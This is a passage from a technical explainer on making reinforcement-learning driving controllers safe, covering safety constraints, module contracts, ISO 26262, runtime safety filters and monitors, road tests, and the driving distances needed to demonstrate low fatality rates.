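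The planner's constraints determine whether it guarantees safety. In the demonstration, each trajectory covers only one second, so a car 40 metres behind a truck and closing in at 20 m/s can satisfy both constraints for that second even though braking at 3 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision. The planner therefore needs another constraint to keep the car out of such states, such as the RSS safe distance. It also needs a fallback for when no trajectory satisfies every constraint, for instance after another driver swerves into the lane.

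Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated their design on a double merge, in which cars arrive from two sides and some from each side have to cross to the other. The networks learned first from human driving and then by RL in a simulator, where two groups of cars took turns learning while the other group acted as traffic. The software and data were proprietary, and the researchers describe the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. They report no crash rate, so their argument is the main support for the design.

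*Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a simpler division, tested in simulated motorway traffic. A deep RL network makes the decisions, standard feedback controllers carry them out, and a safety check looks a short time ahead. The check also made learning more efficient because fewer training runs ended early.

### A road test with 100 cars

A divided design reached public roads in November 2022, when the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth stop-and-go waves. These waves form when drivers overreact to small changes in speed and the drivers behind them overreact in turn. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central server calculates target speeds from traffic data and sends them to the cars. A controller in each car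 combines its target with the car's own measurements.

The layers below the controller depended on the make of car. In the Toyota RAV4s, the controller commanded an acceleration. In the Nissan Rogues and Cadillac XT5s, it changed the settings of the factory adaptive cruise control, which still held the set speed on an open road and kept the selected gap behind a slower vehicle. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, developed an RL policy for each interface and deployed the cruise-control version. That policy could change the target speed, but the factory system operated the throttle and brakes, and the experiment did not automate steering.

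Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an acceleration policy in simulation. The policy has four hidden layers of 64 units. It receives the gap to the car ahead, the speeds of both cars and target speeds for up to a kilometre ahead, and outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². If the time to collision falls to six seconds, a hand-written rule overrides the policy and brakes at 3 m/s². The rule uses a value slightly above the car's actual speed, so it maintains a gap of at least 30 metres when both cars travel at 30 m/s.

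This limit is fixed, but it does not guarantee safety. If the leader braked to a standstill at 6 m/s² with the car following at that gap, the car would hit it at a relative speed of about 13 m/s, even if the car braked at once. Lichtlé and colleagues chose the numbers by rule of thumb and added another safety layer when they put the controller in a real car. They expected a cruise-control version to be safe and smooth because of cruise control's design.

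Such a design relies on the carmaker's safety work. Lee and colleagues give trade secrets as one reason the fleet had no uniform interface. An outsider would therefore struggle to state exactly what each cruise control guarantees. Adaptive cruise control is also a driver-assistance system, so it relies on a person to step in when its braking is not enough.

In simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, average fuel economy rose by 6 to 15%, depending on the traffic, when the policy controlled 4% of cars and other cars changed lanes. The controller that Jang and colleagues deployed combines one policy for low speeds with another for high speeds. In simulated stop-and-go traffic, it raised fuel economy from 37.9 miles per gallon to 46.0 or 49.2, depending on the method for setting target speeds. In free-flowing traffic, it had almost no effect. The low-speed policy alone would have slowed free-flowing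 traffic by 28 to 34%, so the rule for switching between the policies is important.

There is less evidence from the road. The equipped cars made up roughly 2% or more of local traffic, according to *CIRCLES*, the US Department of Energy's record of the project. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), brainai-pro.pages.dev's summary of a Berkeley blog post, reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars. It is unclear how much of this is due to RL, because Lee and colleagues also list hand-written controllers among the techniques for the cars' control layer. All these results concern traffic flow and fuel, and a short test with 100 cars could not have measured the rate of rare crashes.

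### Contracts between modules

To prove that a divided system is safe, engineers have to write down what each module expects from the others. An assume-guarantee contract does this with two statements, an assumption A and a guarantee G. *ScenicProver* (2025) writes both in a form of linear temporal logic, and a drive satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G is true of it. A car-following system could have these contracts:

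| Module | May assume | Must guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The weather is within the operational design domain | A new measurement every 0.1 s, with the gap at most 1 m too high and the leader's speed at most 1 m/s too high |
| Policy | The sensors keep within these error limits | A command within 0.1 s: at least 4 m/s² of braking if the gap is too short, and never more than 2 m/s² of acceleration |
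| Brakes and motor | The road is dry | The car carries out the command within 0.3 s |

The engineer then checks that every assumption follows from another module's guarantee or from the operational design domain. The delays add up to 0.5 seconds, so the safe distance at 30 m/s is 79.1 metres if the leader never brakes harder than 8 m/s². Sensor errors raise this distance to 83.8 metres, so the policy must treat any shorter measured gap at this speed as too short. With this threshold, the RSS proof shows that the car never hits its leader, provided the car starts with a safe gap and the leader doesn't reverse.

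Only the policy's contract concerns the neural network. It covers single decisions, so a network verifier can check it without modelling the sensors, brakes or traffic. Zhu and colleagues' policy would fail this check because it cannot brake at 4 m/s². The engineer could widen the policy's output range or rewrite the contracts for braking at 3 m/s², but the weaker braking requires a much longer gap.

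Contracts also limit the work after a change. If the developer retrains the policy, only the policy's contract needs a new proof. If a new supplier's brakes need 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, the safe distance at 30 m/s grows from 79.1 to 88.5 metres before sensor errors. The policy then needs a new threshold and a new proof, but the evidence about the sensors remains valid.

Some of this checking can be automated. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) restricts contracts to linear constraints, so that each module can be checked with linear programming, a fast standard technique. The paper uses this method to prove a safety property for two simulated vehicles. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) uses contracts to describe the inputs and outputs of neural networks,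 so that engineers can verify the rest of the system without analysing the networks' weights.

Finding suitable contracts is harder than using them, according to *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020), especially when the reasoning is circular. For example, a radar may be accurate only at gaps above two metres, while the policy can keep the gap above two metres only if the radar is accurate. Each guarantee depends on the other, so together they prove nothing. The engineer can break the circle by reasoning one time step at a time. If the gap is above two metres now, the radar is accurate, so the policy reacts correctly and the gap is still above two metres at the next step.

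Another weakness of contracts is that a module satisfies its contract whenever the contract's assumption is false. If the operational design domain excludes thick fog, the sensors can report anything in such fog without breaking their contract. The car must therefore be able to recognise thick fog and stop relying on the proof.

A camera network usually cannot be guaranteed to meet its contract on every drive, so *ScenicProver* also defines the probability that a drive satisfies a contract. If the sensors break their contract in at most 100 drives in a million, the brakes break theirs in at most one in a million, and the policy is proved to always meet its own, the whole system fails in at most 101 drives in a million. This bound holds even if the failures tend to occur together. But the sensors' failure rate has to come from tests, and it applies only to the kind of traffic and weather in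 those tests.

### Splitting an integrity level

Under ISO 26262, a safety requirement inherits the integrity level of the safety goal behind it, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains. For car following in a robotaxi, this is level D, the strictest. The standard lets developers split a level D requirement between two components, which then need levels C and A, B and B, or D and QM. QM stands for quality management. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) classes QM components as not safety-critical, so the normal development process is enough for them.

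According to *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019), each of the two components must be able to fulfil the whole requirement on its own, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Under a B and B split, a car-following policy and a separate emergency brake would each have to be able to prevent rear-end collisions alone. The policy would still need level B evidence that it always brakes hard enough.

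The D and QM split suits a learned policy better because the emergency brake must meet the whole requirement at level D, and the policy needs no special proof for that requirement. This matches the 2016 design, in which the planner alone enforces the constraints. The developer must still show that the policy cannot stop the emergency brake from working.

If both run on the same computer, a fault in one program could overwrite the other's memory or use up its processing time. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that all software on a shared control unit must meet the highest safety level required of any program on it, unless the developer can rule out such interference. Memory protection and a watchdog that monitors timing can prevent the interference. This is harder in automated vehicles, which tend to run many functions on a central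 computer.

The value of an emergency brake as a backup depends on how independent its failures are from the policy's. Suppose each fails to brake on one in 10,000 occasions when braking is necessary. If the failures are independent, both fail on one occasion in 100 million. If just 1% of the failures have a cause that affects both, they both fail on about one occasion in a million, which is a hundred times as often. ISO 26262 calls for an analysis of such common causes and does not let developers simply multiply the probabilities.

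In an automated vehicle, the most likely common cause of failure is perception. If the policy and the emergency brake both get the gap from one camera network, and that network misses a motorcycle, neither will react, even if they run on separate computers with flawless code. The emergency brake needs its own source of perception, such as radar, and the developer has to measure how often the two perception systems miss the same object. Two camera networks may still miss the same rare objects if they were trained on similar images, because both sets of images will contain few examples of them.

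*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) discusses splitting integrity levels through redundancy and diversity, and cites earlier work that verifies the independence of redundant subsystems while the car is running. Such checks could detect that two components rely on the same sensor after an update. A blind spot shared by two networks would be harder to detect, since it only becomes apparent when both miss something.

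### The move to end-to-end models

Several companies have moved from learned modules with narrow tasks to models that compute a trajectory from camera images. Nvidia's Alpamayo models do this, and Tesla and Momenta also train large driving models with RL. Such a model has no component that outputs a gap in metres, so an engineer has no interface at which to write the contracts in the table. Its internal numbers may encode the same information, but retraining can change what they mean, so a proof about such a number would apply to only one version of the model.

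The best reason for this approach is that interfaces discard information. The car-following policy receives only three numbers. A model that works from images could detect brake lights two cars ahead and start slowing a second earlier, which is 30 metres of road at 30 m/s. Engineers could add the brake lights as another input, but they would have to think of every useful cue in advance.

Traffic-smoothing research gives some idea of how much performance a controller loses when it has less information. In one of the simulations by Lichtlé and colleagues, the policy improved fuel economy by 20.0% with information about traffic far ahead and by 16.9% without it. Jang and colleagues describe a hand-designed controller that used such information and saved 16.6% of energy on average over ten simulated scenarios. A network that learned to imitate it from local measurements saved 14.5%. Both losses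 are noticeable but modest, though they concern fuel on a motorway, and missing information about a pedestrian could matter far more.

In a divided system, the planner may block a manoeuvre for reasons the learned part cannot observe, and RL can only teach the learned part to work around this. RL can adjust every stage of an end-to-end model, from image processing to trajectory, to increase the reward. This may produce better driving, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' calculation about rare accidents then applies to the whole driving task.

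A company can still combine an end-to-end model with a conventional safety layer if the model passes its planned trajectory to that layer. Waymo's onboard trajectory check comes close to this. Unlike in the 2016 design, the network plans the path as well as the intentions, and the conventional layer only has to accept or reject the path. Such a check is much easier to verify than the model, but its value for a safety case depends, as with the emergency brake, on whether it has its own information about other road users.

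### When safe modules combine unsafely

Modules that each work as intended can interfere with one another. In the acceleration controller of Lichtlé and colleagues, the policy may command 1.5 m/s² just above the emergency threshold, and the override commands −3 m/s² just below it. A car near the threshold could therefore switch between accelerating and braking hard within a tenth of a second, which is dangerous for the driver behind. The reward discourages this by penalising gaps that would trigger the override. That makes the problem rarer, but only an analysis of the policy and the override together could rule it out.

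The same problem can arise between cars. Jang and colleagues note that both adaptive cruise control and human driving can cause stop-and-go waves. Suppose every car in a line brakes 10% harder than the one ahead. If the first car brakes gently at 1 m/s², the 22nd car behind it brakes at more than 8 m/s². The contracts for the car-following system assumed that no leader brakes harder than 8 m/s², so the cars at the front of the line have together broken an assumption that the cars behind rely on for safety. Checking one car at a time would not reveal this. The contract would need a further guarantee, for example that a car never brakes harder than its leader unless the gap is too short.

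## Monitoring and overriding the policy while it drives

The contracts for the car-following system assume that no leader brakes harder than 8 m/s², that the road is dry and that the sensors stay within their error limits. A proof completed before the drive cannot ensure that these assumptions hold during it, so a runtime monitor checks the car's actual situation as it drives. Checking one state takes far less computation than covering every possible state in advance. But the monitor has only a fraction of a second for each check, and the car needs a safe fallback when a check fails.

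### The Simplex architecture

Many systems that override a learned controller follow the Simplex architecture, which control engineers used before deep RL. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe it as an active controller that makes the decisions and a backup that can override it. For car following, the active controller is the trained policy, which does not need to be trusted. The backup, or fallback controller, can be a few lines of code that brake at 4 m/s². A monitor applies a switching rule to the measured gap and speeds to decide when the backup takes over.

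The switching rule lets the policy's command through if the fallback could still prevent a crash from every state the command might lead to. Otherwise the fallback takes over. It has to do so before the situation looks dangerous, or it will act too late. In the earlier truck example, with a closing speed of 20 m/s and braking limited to 3 m/s², the fallback has to take over at a gap of 67 metres or more, when a crash is still more than three seconds away.

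To show that the car never hits its leader, the developer has to prove four things:

1. The fallback keeps the car safe from every state in a stated set, called the recoverable set here.
2. The monitor passes a command only if every state it could lead to before the next check is in this set, allowing for delays and measurement errors.
3. The fallback's command reaches the brakes in time, whatever the policy's software is doing.
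4. The drive begins in the recoverable set.

For car following, the recoverable set can be all states in which the gap is at least the RSS safe distance, and the RSS proof then covers the first point. As in a divided system, the proof does not depend on the network's weights. A car that kept switching to its fallback would be safe but useless, so the policy still has to drive well.

RL agents have flown a real aircraft under safeguards of this kind. From December 2022, the US Air Force and the research agency DARPA tested them on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, and in 2023 an agent flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could disconnect the agent and take over. This fallback relied on a trained person on board and room to recover, both of which a robotaxi in heavy traffic lacks.

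### One decision and three ways to correct it

Suppose an automated car and the car ahead of it are both driving at 30 m/s, 80 metres apart. The usual assumptions are a response time of 0.5 seconds, braking of 4 m/s² by the automated car and braking of up to 8 m/s² by the lead car. These give a safe distance of 79.1 metres, so the automated car is safe with 0.9 metres to spare. The policy then selects an acceleration of 2 m/s² for half a second.

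If the leader holds its speed, it travels 15 metres in that time and the following car travels 15.25 metres. The gap shrinks by only 0.25 metres, to 79.75 metres, but the safe distance grows by more than eight metres, to 87.5 metres, because the car is now driving at 31 m/s. A filter that requires the next state to keep at least the safe distance therefore rejects the request.

Accelerating would not necessarily have caused a crash, because the original 79.1 metres already allow for half a second of acceleration while the leader brakes hard. But the car would then have had to brake at 4 m/s² until the gap was safe again, even though nothing had happened on the road ahead. The filter stops the policy from making the gap unsafe, but the leader can still do so by braking, and the filter then has to enforce the braking.

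Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ways of correcting an unsafe action into three groups. All of them need a function that labels an action safe only if it has verified the action. This function may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one. In the example, the three methods lead to different commands:

| Method | How it works | Command in the example |
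|---|---|---|
| Masking | Removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses | With whole-number accelerations, 1 and 2 m/s² are unavailable, so 0 is the highest choice |
| Replacement | Discards an unsafe request and substitutes a safe action | The fallback's braking at 4 m/s², or a random safe action |
| Projection | Finds the safe action closest to the request | About 0.2 m/s², the most for which the next gap is still long enough |

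Masking suits policies that choose from a short list of actions, since the filter can check each one. Kalweit and colleagues, for example, use it to restrict lane changes. Replacement needs only one safe action that is always available. Projection changes the policy's chosen action as little as possible, but requires solving an optimisation problem at every step.

### The barrier-function filter

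A common form of projection uses a barrier function h, which is zero or more in safe states. If p is the acceleration the policy requests, the filter looks for the acceleration a that solves this problem:

minimise (a − p)²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh

The constraint lets h fall quickly far from danger, where h is large, but not at all when h = 0. The engineer chooses the constant κ, which determines how early the filter intervenes. The general form allows other increasing functions of h in place of κh. Krasowski and colleagues explain that if the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the problem is a quadratic program, for which fast solvers exist.

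The car-following problem is simple enough to solve by hand. For a leader at constant speed and braking of up to 3 m/s², the barrier function was h = gap − w²/6, where w is the closing speed. The gap shrinks at the rate w, and w grows at the rate a, so h changes at the rate −w − wa/3. While the car is closing in, the constraint therefore becomes

a ≤ 3κh/w − 3

and the filter passes on either the policy's request or this limit, whichever is lower. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limits are:

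| Gap | Limit with κ = 0.5 per second | Limit with κ = 0.2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2.0 m/s² | −1.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0.5 m/s² | −1.6 m/s² |
| 30 m | −1.0 m/s² | −2.2 m/s² |
| 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.8 m/s² |
| 16.7 m | −3.0 m/s² | −3.0 m/s² |

Both versions brake fully at 16.7 metres, the last point at which full braking can prevent a crash. With the smaller κ, the car starts braking much earlier and more gently, and the policy has less freedom at long gaps. A real controller that decides ten times a second would need a small margin, because the formula assumes acceleration can change continuously.

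If another car cuts in and leaves a gap of ten metres at this closing speed, h is negative and the formula requires more than 3 m/s² of braking, so the problem has no solution within the car's limits. Krasowski and colleagues also found that small rounding errors could make a problem unsolvable. A barrier-function filter therefore still needs a fallback controller. It also needs a suitable h, which is hard to find when obstacles are moving.

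### A comparison of the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on the simulated tasks of balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five RL algorithms and ten training runs for each. The filtered policies never violated the safety limits after training had converged, but the unfiltered ones still did.

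On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Projection did worse partly because it puts the action at the edge of the safe set, which can leave very few safe actions at the next step, especially if the policy outputs several unsafe actions in a row. Masking was at a disadvantage because the version tested for continuous actions only works when the set of safe actions is a box with the same centre as the full action range.

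They recommend replacing unsafe actions unless a developer already has a barrier function or a similar formulation. This advice may not carry over to cars. In the main comparison, the replacement was a randomly chosen safe action, which is fine for a simulated drone. A car that chose at random between holding its speed and braking at 4 m/s² would alarm its passengers and the driver behind. A fixed fallback action avoids the randomness, and in the experiments it was among the best methods when training also penalized each intervention.

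### Verifying planned trajectories on the road

Instead of checking a single acceleration, a monitor can check the whole trajectory that the car plans to follow. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, do this with any planner, including a learned one. Their method repeats these steps as the car drives:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do.
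2. A prediction program calculates every place that each of them could legally reach in the next few seconds.
3. The monitor finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car could still avoid all these places.
4. From that point, it plans an emergency trajectory that brakes or swerves and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely.
5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the planned trajectory up to that point. If it fails, the car continues on its previous verified trajectory, including the emergency part.

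The safety argument is an induction like the one for RSS. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and every later cycle ends with either a new verified trajectory or the rest of an old one. Pek and Althoff do not allow machine learning in the emergency planner because the planner has to be fast and auditable.

Swerving gives the method more freedom than braking alone. The tests used 4 m/s² for the car's own braking, 8 m/s² for sideways acceleration and reaction times of 0.3 seconds, while other vehicles could brake at up to 5 m/s². With these settings, the paper's formulas give a required gap of 9.0 metres between two cars driving at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) if the car behind can only brake, but 3.8 metres if it can move into a free lane.

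Pek and Althoff made 127 test drives with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they deliberately used a bad planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car without reacting to it. The emergency trajectory began after seven seconds, and the BMW stopped directly in front of the foam car. In another test, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. It also swerved around a foam pedestrian, with sideways acceleration of up to 4.8 m/s². None of the drives resulted in a collision.

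They also wanted to know how often the method would interfere with normal driving. They recorded a human driver on four trips along a 17-kilometre route into Munich in afternoon traffic, and later checked the driver's actions as if a planner had proposed them. On the trip with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks (98.36%) succeeded. The paper's percentages give the following breakdown of the 101 failures:

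| Reason for the failed check | Number | Was the situation actually unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Model did not contain the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find an emergency trajectory | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

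More than half of the interventions would therefore have been unnecessary, although these make up only 0.87% of all checks, or roughly 12 seconds in a drive of about 23 minutes. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Better maps, right-of-way rules and a more reliable solver could probably remove most of them.

These results provide less information about missed dangers. In theory the method misses none, as long as other road users stay within the assumed limits. But the settings assume that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, and a running person is faster than that. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 5, the required gap at 50 km/h rises from 9.0 to 16.2 metres. The monitor would treat a gap of ten metres as safe, but it could be too short if the vehicle ahead braked hard.

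Prediction and emergency planning together took about 36 milliseconds per check on a computer in the car, so the method could keep up with a planner that produces 20 new trajectories a second.

### Checking a certificate as the system runs

When a trained network serves as the barrier function, a verifier normally has to check it over the entire state space, but Henzinger and colleagues check it only over the part the system is about to enter.

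The monitor needs only the limits on the policy's commands, not access to the policy itself. From the current state, it calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time. Only if this region touches an unsafe state does the monitor look for the boundary where the learned barrier function is zero. With ReLU units, the barrier function is piecewise linear, so the monitor can check the barrier conditions on each piece of the boundary inside the region using only linear inequalities. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a fallback before the system reaches the place where the certificate is wrong.

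Henzinger and colleagues tested this monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another satellite, with six state variables and a decision every 0.1 seconds. They did not test it on a car. A conventional verifier needed 50 seconds for the smallest barrier network and 253 seconds for the next. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, it had not finished after two hours. The monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step for all the networks, even when predicting 20 seconds ahead.

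The conventional verifier had found the largest certificate, with 16 layers, to be faulty. For that certificate, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated runs when it looked four seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Many of these warnings may have concerned places the satellite would never have reached, because the region covers every command within the limits. The monitor raised no warnings for the two smallest certificates, which the verifier had proved correct.

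A car's monitor would need to look fairly far ahead. Henzinger and colleagues suggest the time required to stop the vehicle as a natural choice. For a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², that is 7.5 seconds. By then, a vehicle ahead that started at the same speed and may brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² could be anywhere along a 225-metre stretch. That region would almost always touch an unsafe state, so the monitor would have to examine the boundary at nearly every step. The simulated satellite task is much easier in this respect because the satellite's target doesn't brake unexpectedly.

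Runtime checks can also build on an incomplete proof. Henzinger and colleagues describe a method by Corsi and colleagues that uses a verifier to find the regions where a policy may be unsafe, then applies a filter only in those regions. For the car-following policy, the filter could stay off at long gaps, where a proof already covers every decision.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and likely failures

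All the monitors so far need a model of the vehicle and a definition of unsafe states. Others detect signs that the policy may be about to fail. The simplest detect unfamiliar inputs. For the car-following policy, such a monitor could store the combinations of gap and speeds from training and raise an alarm when the current combination is far from all of them. Camera images are harder to compare directly, so developers can compare a network's activations for the new image with those for the training images, or train several networks and check whether they disagree.

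An unfamiliar input can be harmless. A gap of 300 metres on an empty road may never have occurred in training, but almost any action is safe there. A policy can also make bad decisions on familiar inputs, for example if the reward encouraged it to follow too closely throughout training. These monitors are therefore more useful for detecting that the car has left the conditions its evidence covers than for predicting crashes.

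Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, presents SMARLA, a monitor designed to predict safety violations directly. SMARLA uses Q-values, the policy's estimates of future reward for each action, to group situations into abstract states. It records which states have occurred during the drive and passes this record to a model trained on earlier safe and unsafe runs. The model estimates the probability of a violation, with a confidence interval. Zolfagharian tested SMARLA on two standard control problems and a highway-driving task.

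The developer has to choose how high the probability must be to trigger an alarm. In the thesis, Zolfagharian compares thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, applied to the estimate or to either end of its confidence interval. A low threshold on the upper end gives the earliest warnings and the most false alarms. Zolfagharian rates the settings by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of violations caught. For a car, this score is only a starting point because it weights both shares equally, while failing to predict a crash is much worse than braking unnecessarily.

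A false-alarm rate that looks low can still produce many false alarms. If the policy makes ten decisions per second, a rate of 0.1% per decision means one false alarm every 100 seconds. Even a much better monitor, which catches 95% of dangerous failures and raises one false alarm per 100 hours, would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one if the policy fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. The car should therefore respond mildly at first, for instance by increasing its gap, and brake hard only when an alarm is based on an actual loss of safe distance.

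The warning also has to come early enough. At 30 m/s, a car with a response time of half a second and braking of 4 m/s² needs 127.5 metres to stop, so it needs the warning at least 4.25 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle. With two seconds' warning, it would still hit the obstacle at 23 m/s. A monitor that predicts nearly every crash two seconds in advance would therefore have excellent accuracy but prevent few of these crashes.

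Q-value estimates also come from the same training as the policy, so both may be wrong in a situation that training did not cover. Monitors that check the physical model do not have this problem. Krasowski and colleagues describe a cruise-control design by Fulton and Platzer in which one monitor limits the policy to actions proven safe and another compares the car's actual motion with the model's prediction. If the model predicts that braking will slow the car at 4 m/s² but it slows at only 2 m/s², perhaps because of ice, the second monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. It can detect the mismatch only after braking has begun, when the gap may already be too short for an icy road.

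### Caution in traffic and the lack of a safe place to wait

The most common practical objection to safety filters is that they make cars too cautious. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly strict filter may leave only trivial actions, such as standing at the side of the road forever. On a busy motorway, other drivers will move into a gap of 79 metres. If one cuts in 40 metres ahead while both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the RSS rule requires the car behind to brake at 4 m/s² until the gap is safe again. This takes about 1.2 seconds and slows the car by nearly 5 m/s (17 km/h). If it happens every few minutes, it is unpleasant for passengers and may cause stop-and-go waves behind the car.

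The recorded drives into Munich are the best evidence that a filter can be less intrusive, since more than 98% of the checks succeeded even on the worst trip. But Pek and Althoff analysed the recordings afterwards, so no intervention affected the traffic. The route covered city streets and country roads but no long stretches of motorway, where gaps and cut-ins matter most. Designers could also give the car three seconds to restore the gap after a cut-in, as the formalised German motorway rule does. The car would then brake more gently but be exposed for longer if the vehicle that cut in braked hard.

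The fallback can also be dangerous at high speed. A drone can hover, but a car at 30 m/s needs 7.5 seconds and 112.5 metres to stop at 4 m/s², and may then be standing in a lane of fast traffic. Pek and Althoff require an emergency trajectory to end in a safe state, such as a standstill in a suitable area. They do not consider vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because the law requires those drivers to keep their distance. Krasowski and colleagues call this "legal safety", which excludes unavoidable collisions caused by others, so a car can meet this standard and still be hit from behind.

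A better fallback would keep driving at a safe distance or move to the shoulder. But it would then need more code to steer, recognise lanes and check for other vehicles, and each added capability makes it harder to prove anything about the fallback. A motorway car could have two fallbacks, one that follows the lane at a safe distance while the sensors work and a simpler one that brakes if they fail.

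### When the filter has the same blind spot

Like the separate emergency brake, a filter that uses the same perception software as the policy will miss the same objects. Krasowski and colleagues therefore argue that the perception system also needs verification, to show that its errors stay within known limits. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view, which is harder to justify than anything in their safety proof.

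Filters help when the perception system correctly estimates its own uncertainty. If it gives a motorcycle's position as somewhere within a five-metre stretch, the filter can treat the whole stretch as occupied. In the Munich recordings, 18 of the 47 justified interventions were due to high uncertainty. A filter cannot compensate in this way for an object that the perception system fails to report.

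### Policies that lean on the filter

A filter can also affect what the policy learns. Suppose it is active during training and replaces every unsafe acceleration with gentle braking. When the policy chooses to accelerate towards the car ahead, it receives the reward for gentle braking, so training may reinforce the unsafe choice. The trained policy would then depend on the filter for ordinary driving as well as emergencies. If the filter failed or used a wrong sensor reading, a policy that had never learned to keep a safe distance would control the car.

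Krasowski and colleagues tested several remedies. Deducting points whenever the filter intervened worked best, producing the highest rewards and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. The filtered policies also earned more than the average unfiltered one. The team also tried recording the corrected action instead of the policy's original one, so that the algorithm learned from what had actually happened. This helped with projection but made replacement worse, probably because a replacement can be very different from anything the policy would have done.

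As with any other term in the reward, the policy may accept the penalty in exchange for driving faster. Developers can measure how much a policy depends on its filter by counting interventions and by checking how often the car crashes in simulation with the filter off. Training without a filter does not fully solve the problem either, because the filter's interventions on the road can put the car in situations the policy never encountered in training.

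### From small tasks to large driving models

Marzari and colleagues point out that researchers have demonstrated shielding mainly in small RL tasks with discrete states and actions. This is particularly true of shields derived automatically from a temporal-logic specification. Deriving one requires building a table of states and finding the safe actions in each, and Krasowski and colleagues note that this effort grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. Another exact technique, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes impractical beyond about four state variables.

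The limit applies less to filters that calculate safety from the current state. The BMW tests demonstrate this in continuous space, on a full-size car with a deliberately unsafe planner. The size of the policy does not affect such a filter, because it only needs the proposed trajectory. The task becomes harder as the number of road users and the variety of their possible actions increase.

The evidence for deep RL on real vehicles is thinner. From 620 search results, Krasowski and colleagues identified 47 works with hard safety guarantees during both training and use. Few of these dealt with complex nonlinear systems, and real-world use was limited. One exception is a filter that Kochdumper and colleagues tested on a physical F1TENTH, a small model racing car. Most of the 47 works also use simple specifications, such as avoiding an area or reaching a target, while a filter for city traffic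 would have to handle traffic lights and right of way. Missing right-of-way rules caused 33 of the 54 unnecessary interventions in the Munich recordings.

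## Testing, and building a safety case from partial evidence

Nobody can prove that a camera system detects every motorcycle, so developers have to measure how often it fails. The same is true of other assumptions behind the proofs, such as how hard other drivers brake. The most direct test of the whole car is to drive it and count the crashes, but serious crashes are so rare that this requires driving an enormous distance.

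### How far a car has to drive

Suppose a car has a probability F of failing in each mile. The probability that it completes n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−Fn) when F is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below F, a tester needs a distance that a car with rate F would have only a 5% chance of completing without a failure:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/F ≈ 3/F

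*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this formula to the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. NHTSA (2026) estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which gives 272 million miles.

Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require 294 million miles. The full-year figure is the better benchmark because the rate tends to be lower in the first half. For the first half of 2025, for example, NHTSA originally estimated 1.06.

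These distances assume that nobody dies during the test. With one death, the tester needs 431 million miles to support the same claim, and with two deaths 572 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for two harder questions, and the last column of the table updates their results:

| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | At 1.10 |
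|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than this (no deaths during the test) | 275 million miles | 272 million miles |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 8.7 billion miles |
| The car's death rate is lower than this, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11.3 billion miles | 11.2 billion miles |

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are therefore not enough to compare death rates. At the average US rate, about 2.2 people would have died over that distance, so even a record with no deaths could be partly luck. The UN benchmark of a competent and careful driver is also stricter than the average. If such a driver causes half as many deaths per mile, the distance that must be driven without a death to demonstrate the same level of safety doubles.

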